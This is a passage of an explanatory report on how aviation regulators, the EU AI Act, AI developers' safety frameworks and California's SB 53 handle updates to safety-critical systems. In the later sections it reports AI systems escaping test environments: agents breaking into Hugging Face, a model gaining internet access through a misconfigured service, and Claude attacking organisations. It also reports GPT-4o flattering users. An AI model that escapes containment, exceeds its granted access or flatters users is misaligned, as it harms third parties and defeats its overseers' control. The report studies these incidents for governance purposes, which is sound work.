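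The difference in remedies also helps explain why the authorities wanted less evidence to ground the A320 than the MAX. They grounded thousands of A320s after one incident with 22 minor injuries, while the US investigation was still open and EASA described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". After the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, the FAA let the MAX keep flying. Grounding an A320 took it out of service for a few hours, whereas grounding the MAX would take it out of service until Boeing had a fix, which had no expected date. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when a grounding causes little disruption. But the disruption doesn't measure how dangerous the aircraft is, and an authority that gives it too much weight will be slowest to act on the faults that are hardest to repair.

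The three days also cover only the installation. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the JetBlue incident, and the affected aircraft kept carrying passengers in the meantime. Investigators had to recover the flight data and send the computers to their maker, Thales, in France for examination. A comparison of repair speeds should include the time needed to find the fault, which a ready-made remedy does not shorten.

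Returning to an earlier software version is not automatically the safe choice. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* points out that L104 was itself a safety update, designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Airlines that removed it exposed their passengers again, at least for a time, to whatever danger it had reduced. Airbus and EASA evidently judged the new danger to be worse than the old one, which is easy to accept when the new danger is structural failure.

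Old software may also need old hardware. According to Aviation Week, about 1,000 of the oldest affected aircraft had received new hardware to run L104, so mechanics had to reinstall the previous equipment. An airline that had scrapped its old computers would have had to wait for spares. A manufacturer that wants to be able to go back to an earlier version has to preserve that version and everything it needs to run, and keep the version approved.

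EASA's emergency directive named L103+ as the only acceptable version for the affected aircraft. This was clear, but it would have blocked any better software that Airbus produced later. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced it, keeps the ban on L104 but also accepts any later version that Airbus's approved instructions allow. Airlines can therefore move to newer software without waiting for EASA to rewrite its order. EASA settled on this wording more than seven months after the emergency, following a two-week public consultation. It had ordered the return to the old version much more quickly.

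### When airlines refuse an update

In 2026 a different software fault in the 737 MAX showed that customers can also force a return to earlier software. The fault affected the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its planned route. If pilots abandoned a landing and then changed the programmed route in a particular way, the aircraft could lose the automated function that controls its height along the route. The autopilot kept working, but the pilots had more to do at a busy moment.

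An airline told Boeing about the problem in November 2024, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Boeing decided in February 2025 that it was not a safety issue. In 2026, after operators sent more information, Boeing convened a formal safety review board. It sent the board's findings to the FAA in September, 22 months after the airline's report. In August, Boeing had told airlines that a software fix would be ready sometime in 2028.

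Southwest and United told Boeing that they would not accept new aircraft with the affected software and wanted the previous version. Boeing then returned new aircraft to the older software so that it could keep delivering them, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* (2026) reports. No authority had ordered this. A large airline employs pilots and engineers who can judge an update, and it can withhold payment for an aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars. A patient with a pacemaker or the owner of a single car has far less power over the manufacturer.

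The FAA did not restrict aircraft already in service, but it delayed approving a new model, the MAX 10, until it had reviewed the fault. AVweb's *FAA Delays 737 MAX 10 Certification Over Software Issue* adds that the agency had certified the MAX 7 in August, the same month Boeing alerted airlines. The MAX 7 also had the affected software. Until it approved the MAX 10, the FAA had the kind of leverage over Boeing that European governments have over Tesla's driving software.

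On 5 October the FAA's review board was reported to have found no safety concern. The agency said that pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and receive clear indications, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*. The MAX 10's certification could go ahead while Boeing worked on a permanent fix. The finding supports Boeing's original judgement, but Boeing had made that judgement alone and kept to it for more than a year before the board reached its finding. The finding doesn't require airlines to install the newer software.

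## The EU AI Act: changes that require a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats a substantially changed AI system as a new product. Most AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk never need an authority's approval. Instead, the company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, checks that it meets the legal requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment, and the provider must repeat it after a substantial change.

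High-risk systems do certain sensitive jobs, such as ranking job applicants, or serve as safety parts in products such as machinery. The rules for these systems start to apply only in December 2027, so no provider has yet had to repeat a conformity assessment. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document the models and, for the most capable ones, manage the risk of large-scale harm, but they do not carry out conformity assessments. The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since August 2026.

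### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the customer who already uses it. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system or affect its compliance with the high-risk requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

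The Act leaves some doubt about whether a change requires a new assessment only if it does affect compliance, or also if it might. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Article 3(23) covers only changes that do affect compliance. The article prevails if the two conflict, because recitals explain an EU law but are not binding. A cautious provider would still follow the recital, since the provider cannot know the effect of a change before testing it.

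*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, applies the definition to a tool that a retailer bought to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or commented on the series that includes the paper.

| Change to the hiring tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated this |
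| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear, because the tool affects more people but still ranks applicants |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear, because results may shift between groups of applicants |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and training data do not |
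| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool | Depends on which changes the first assessment covered |

If the provider first assessed the tool for all kinds of jobs, using it for all of them later is not a change of purpose. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more before launch, but spares the provider and its customers repeated assessments afterwards.

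The definition also applies to one system at a time, so it can miss dangers that arise when systems interact. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second vendor's software monitors patients afterwards and sounds an alarm sooner for those with high scores. The first vendor then retrains its software, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm software. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

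### Who decides, and who can overrule the decision

The provider first judges whether a change requires a new assessment. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including employment, education and law enforcement, the provider also carries out the assessment. According to The Art of Service, a publisher of compliance guides, some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules goes through the procedure for that product. If a notified body has certified a system, the provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the changes need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

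For the other systems, a provider that decides a change is not substantial does not have to report that decision. It must still describe relevant changes in its technical documentation, which officials can request. An American device maker is in a similar position when it writes a memo instead of filing with the FDA.

National market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider. If an authority suspects that a system is dangerous, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The provider has at most 15 working days to comply. The authority can also reject a provider's claim that a system is not high-risk. When one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office does this work instead, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

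### A hiring tool that learns in use

Some AI systems keep learning as people use them, and they could not lawfully operate if each adjustment needed a new assessment. Article 43 therefore exempts changes to such a system and its performance if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and adjusts itself every week to match recruiters' decisions. The vendor describes this learning in its documentation and sets two limits. The tool must agree with a panel of experienced recruiters on at least 80 percent of test applications. The share of women it shortlists must be at least 0.90 times the share of men.

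| | At launch | After six months | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 82% | 86% | At least 80% |
| Men shortlisted | 30% | 32% | |
| Women shortlisted | 29% | 27% | |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.97 | 0.84 | At least 0.90 |

The tool now agrees with the panel more often, but it shortlists too few women, perhaps because it has copied the preferences of a few recruiters. Its weekly changes were exempt from a new assessment while the ratio stayed above 0.90. The ratio has now fallen to 0.84, which is outside what the vendor planned, and the growing gap between men and women probably affects compliance. The vendor should go back to a version that met both limits, or change the tool and carry out a new assessment.

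The vendor also needs data on enough applicants to detect the problem. If the figures come from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the true ratio could plausibly lie from 0.74 to 0.97, so the tool may not have crossed the limit. With 10,000 of each, the range narrows to 0.81 to 0.88. A careful vendor would decide beforehand how many applicants it needs and what to do about a borderline result.

The exemption in Article 43 mentions only systems that continue to learn. A provider that retrains its model once a year can instead rely on the definition of "substantial modification", which excludes any change the provider planned in the initial assessment. CERRE applies the definition this way to the hospital's risk software. This resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices, except that for most high-risk systems no authority reviews the plan before the provider uses it. The vendor in the example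 could have set its limit at 0.80 without approval from anyone outside the company.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that changes somebody else's system can take over the provider's duties. Under *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an AI system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

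The third case needs no technical change. If a company licenses a general chatbot and uses it to build a tool that filters job applications, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear if the company gives the chatbot to all its staff and someone in the personnel department uses it to summarise and compare CVs. CERRE warns that a strict reading would turn many ordinary customers into providers, with duties they never expected.

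The original provider usually has to help the new one. Since the amendments of July 2026, this expressly includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose products have a reason to do so, and a customer who ignores the restriction may have to assess a system without knowing how it works. A separate paragraph requires suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the help they will give, and it contains no such exception. It is unsettled how the two provisions fit together.

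The Act does not seem to require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider. The provider may therefore keep sending updates to a system that no longer matches the one it tested.

### Systems already on the market

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems sold before the new dates get more favourable treatment, as *Article 111*, a guide to that provision, explains.

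| What is already on the market | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring or education, sold before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in products with their own safety rules, sold before 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
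| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027, even if unchanged |

A "significant change" here means essentially the same as a substantial modification, according to *Recital 177*. The recital says the exemption gives companies time to adapt and lets people keep using existing systems.

The exemption gives providers a reason to leave a system unchanged. Suppose a vendor began selling a hiring tool in 2027 and finds in 2029 that it underrates older applicants. If the vendor redesigns the tool to fix this, it may have to meet every high-risk requirement, including those unrelated to age. If it leaves the tool unchanged, it does not have to meet any of them, although laws against discrimination still apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline is also enough to exempt later units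 of the same type and model. Vendors therefore have an incentive to launch a product by November 2027 and then keep selling it with few changes.

An older system has no initial conformity assessment, so its provider cannot point to a list of planned changes. That makes it harder to show that an update is routine. Competition will still push vendors to update, since customers may not want a hiring tool with five-year-old software. Vendors may also have to change tools built on a hosted general-purpose model, because developers of such models regularly retire old versions.

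Lawmakers could have set a deadline for all older systems to comply, as they did for those used by public authorities. This would have cost companies more, and some would have withdrawn products that worked well. But without a deadline, the systems with the least documentation can stay in use the longest.

### Vagueness and delay

Companies complain that they cannot tell a routine update from a substantial modification, and in June 2026 they were still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on the difference. A provider that guesses wrong either pays for an assessment it did not need or sells a system illegally.

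Defenders of the definition can answer that the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product law has long used a similar test. A change meets that test if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. EU officials have also published worked examples for medical software and drafted some for cybersecurity updates. A single numerical threshold could hardly suit both a hiring tool and a power grid, and it would soon be out of date. CERRE recommends general criteria, lists of changes that do and do not count, and numerical thresholds only where they are feasible.

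Examples should settle the easy cases, but hard ones will remain because a retrained model may behave differently in ways nobody has thought to test. The new hazard in a rebuilt machine, by contrast, is often visible.

The other complaint is that reassessment delays repairs. A change that improves compliance still affects it, so a provider that fixes a dangerous fault may have to reassess the system before releasing the fix. CERRE fears that a broad reading of the rule would discourage providers from improving their systems.

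In most cases the delay should be short. Under the *Blue Guide*, a company does not have to repeat tests on parts of a product that a change has not affected, and a software update that does not affect compliance counts as maintenance. Most providers also assess their own systems, so they do not have to wait for an official. In the inequality p × c × D > h × T, the provider largely controls T, the length of the review, but it also controls c, the chance that the review catches a fault. A company in a hurry may reduce both. The complaint is stronger for systems that need a notified body, because the provider has to wait for that body while the fault continues to do harm.

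A lenient rule would also let small updates add up unnoticed. The FDA tries to prevent this by comparing each device with the last version it cleared. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it admits that these checks would themselves be a burden.

### Changing somebody else's general-purpose model

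When a developer updates its own general-purpose model, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its life. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

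Such changes are hard to measure, so the Commission uses computing power as an indicator. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) sets out, the modifier becomes a provider if

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that adapts the model to legal work with 10²² operations uses a thousandth of that and does not become a provider. If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how many operations the original developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

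The computation threshold is easy to apply, and a company can calculate whether it will cross it before starting a modification. But a modification's danger does not closely track the computation it uses. Somebody can train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a very small fraction of the original training computation, which may greatly change the model's systemic risk while staying far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could look at the effects instead, but it would need a way to measure them. Its Joint Research Centre has proposed comparing a model's behaviour before and after the modification, as part of deciding whether the result is a new model. A behavioural test would come closer to what the Act is meant to control, but it would cost more, and the result would depend on which questions the testers chose.

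### Update duties under the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways.

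Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the encyclopaedia entry of the same name. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European signatories include Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the first list of signatories included no large Chinese developers.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write two main documents, a framework and a model report. The framework describes the company's general approach to managing serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The model report explains why the risks of one model are acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so each developer writes some of the triggers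 for its own updates.

| Event | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company has good reason to think its framework is no longer adequate, or that it is not following it | Review the framework and update it if necessary | Update without undue delay after the review |
| No such event occurs | Review the framework anyway | Every 12 months from the model's release |
| The company plans a change to a model that materially undermines its explanation of why the risks are acceptable | Repeat the full risk assessment and update the model report | Before releasing the change |
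| Something else undermines the explanation, such as a serious incident or a new way of using the model | Repeat the full risk assessment and update the model report | Within a reasonable time of learning of it |
| The company confirms an updated framework or model report | Give it to the AI Office | Five business days |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months |

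Reasons to update a model report include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. Better testing methods can also be a reason, because they may show that an earlier assessment was wrong even if the model has not changed. The AI Office can let a developer submit a report up to 15 business days late if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

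A company does not need to send the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model for every risk identified.

Suppose a developer wants to relax the safety classifier on a hosted model because it blocks too many harmless biology questions, but the model report relies on that classifier to prevent help with biological weapons. If tests show that the relaxed version would let more dangerous requests through, the developer must repeat its risk assessment before the release. If the tests show no difference, it can conclude that the explanation in its report still holds and release the change without updating the report. In that case, the developer decides based on its own tests, and the AI Office may not hear about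 the decision until the next regular report.

Signatories to the Code must consider a model's tools and safeguards, as well as its weights, when they assess risk. This partly answers Abraham and Bucknall's criticism that existing rules neglect the software around a model. But the Code uses words such as "materially" and "reasonable", which let developers set the threshold. The Code sensibly allows an urgent patch to go out at once if it only strengthens a safeguard, because it does not undermine the case for the model's safety. A release that adds dangerous abilities has to wait for the full assessment.

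### The Commission's powers since August 2026

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release or update a general-purpose model, but the Commission has been able to intervene through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can first request documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong or misleading answer.

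If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which may include the source code. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of outside experts that advises it.

Article 93 lets the Commission require changes. It can ask a developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The two sides may hold talks first, and if the developer offers commitments in those talks, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer could therefore be required to keep a safeguard that it had introduced voluntarily.

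*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A developer could recall a hosted model by ending access to it in the EU, but recalling an open-weight model could only stop further official downloads.

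The Act has no detailed procedure for bringing a restricted model back. In practice, the developer would have to convince the Commission that it had dealt with the reason for the restriction, or challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the first of these powers, requesting information. It sent its first requests in late August (24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 29 August according to Mondaq). In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

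The next requests followed incidents over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had left Claude connected to the real internet by mistake.

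On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). KultureGeek reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and that their replies arrived on 24 November.

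On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The article said the Commission first asked about the incidents in October. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Earlier headlines about an EU "investigation" referred to these requests. The Commission had not announced a model evaluation, required any change, restricted or recalled a model, or fined anyone under these rules. Its proceedings over the chatbot Grok are based on a different law, the Digital Services Act.

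The companies may argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

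Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to manage risks from development as well as use. The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that customers already use than for one that has never been released. If the exemption covers unreleased models completely, the Commission could demand changes to a model on sale but could not demand changes to a more dangerous one still in testing until it was released.

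## AI developers' own rules and the US state laws that enforce them

The EU's Code of Practice lets AI developers set some of the conditions that trigger a reassessment of their models. Leading developers began doing this almost two years before the Code appeared. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a voluntary safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards a model needs before release. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them decide most of its contents.

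### When a developer tests a model again

The first frameworks tied new tests to "effective compute", meaning the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for better training methods.

| Developer | First framework | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | After any increase of more than twofold, or a major breakthrough in methods |
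| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | After every sixfold increase, and every three months of further training |

If a developer trained a model with three times the effective compute of the last one it had tested, OpenAI's rule called for new tests immediately, while the other two rules did not call for them until three months had passed. Nobody had shown which compute multiple was right. The three-month limit existed because a developer can improve a finished model with better tools or a little more training, using hardly any extra compute. The EU's compute threshold for modified models can miss the same kind of improvement.

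In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval between tests to six months. It also admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. A longer interval gives testers time to be thorough, but a developer that improves a model every month can make five rounds of changes before the next tests are due.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds a public discussion if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

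Anyone with the figures can check whether compute has quadrupled, which is harder to do for "significantly more capable", the kind of vague phrase that Abraham and Bucknall criticised. But outsiders rarely have the figures, and they may learn more from a regular report on the risks themselves.

Anthropic had changed its commitments before. Its AI Safety Levels set increasingly strict safeguards, and in 2023 it promised to define level four before releasing a model that needed level three. It released Claude Opus 4 under level three in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy by then described the abilities that would require level four, but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published its revisions. It had good reason to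 revise rules written before anyone had tried to use them, but a promise is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. The framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how people can use existing ones, but it covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

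OpenAI must test its models to discover unexpected gains in their capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company planned automated tests to keep up with frequent updates, along with deeper reviews. OpenAI also kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

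Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed multiples. Its September 2025 framework relies on regular testing. An internal council reviews any material change to a model's safety case (the written argument that the model's risks are acceptable).

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. These insiders face the same conflict of interest as the Airbus engineers who approve their employer's repairs.

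### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with almost anything and praised bad ideas. Users posted answers in which it congratulated people for stopping their psychiatric medication. The update had not made the model better at hacking or biology, so the thresholds in OpenAI's framework were little help.

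In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

| Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests on fixed sets of questions | Good |
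| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who talked with the model | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because the measurements were favourable and only the testers' impressions were unfavourable. In the inequality p × c × D > h × T, c was close to zero for this fault because no test looked for it. The trial with users was misleading because a flattering model is likely to score well with the people it flatters. The testers had the best evidence, but they had no measurement to weigh against the favourable ones.

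OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Late on 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days. OpenAI could move quickly because, like the airlines that repaired their A320s, it still had an older version that worked.

The company then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates first, and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update properly because it expected few people to notice. A volunteer trial uses early users to find faults, as Beattie and colleagues advised for security patches, but the users' approval alone should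 not count as a pass.

### The holds of 2026

After an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers began to hold back training as well as releases. OpenAI paused internal work on its model Astra on 7 August because it might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

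On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September the company halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

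OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review between one stage of a model's life and the next.

| Stage | Who or what uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated computer systems | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | The model's own reliability, limits on the systems around it, and monitoring |
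| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | The same, for much broader use |

Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. This is better than assessing mainly the model's ability, because the same model can be safe in an isolated test system and dangerous with access to employees' accounts. ITHome reports that OpenAI also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's leaders still make the decisions, and the post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them.

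On 30 November, Anthropic announced two separate holds, which some news reports treated as one. The first paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as writing that the classifiers meant to catch misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with the classifiers. The second hold had restricted employees' use of one model while Anthropic improved monitoring.

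The second hold postponed the start of the next model's training from November to January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic wanted six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to better protect its model weights from theft. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

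Amodei says six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's February 2026 policy would not require a company without a significant lead to pause, so Anthropic seems to have done more than its own rules required. It could equally have decided against the holds. Investors did not react badly to them. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A one-day price change has many causes, though, and a longer hold would be a harder test of investors' tolerance for delays.

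### Outside evaluators inside the company

Developers have long let outsiders test some models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. But a tester who receives a finished model shortly before release learns little about how the company trained it, monitored it or used it internally.

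In 2026 Anthropic embedded evaluators in the company with what it calls "employee-like access". They come from METR and SecureBio, two organisations that study AI risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. They could notice a weakened safeguard or a skipped test while it could still be corrected.

METR has already published a finding that was not clearly in Anthropic's interest. After Anthropic invited it to review internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

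However, the evaluators have no veto, and the company that gives them access can presumably also withdraw it. Amodei has proposed that the law require testing and embedded evaluators.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

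| Occasion | What a large developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one | Publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | Before or at release |
| No particular event | Review the framework and update it as appropriate | Once a year |
| It makes a material change to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification | Within 30 days |
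| It uses frontier models internally | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| It discovers a critical safety incident | Report it to the same office | Within 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

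No state official approves a model or an update. A developer may publish its report and release the model on the same day, even if the report describes a serious risk. The state can act afterwards if the company has broken its own framework or misled the public about it. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The public cannot sue over such a breach, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

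A $1 million penalty is about 1/81,000 of what Anthropic raised in November. It will deter a large developer only if a court counts many violations, or if the bad publicity costs more than the fine.

Earlier versions of California's law were stricter. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to undergo annual audits and be able to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

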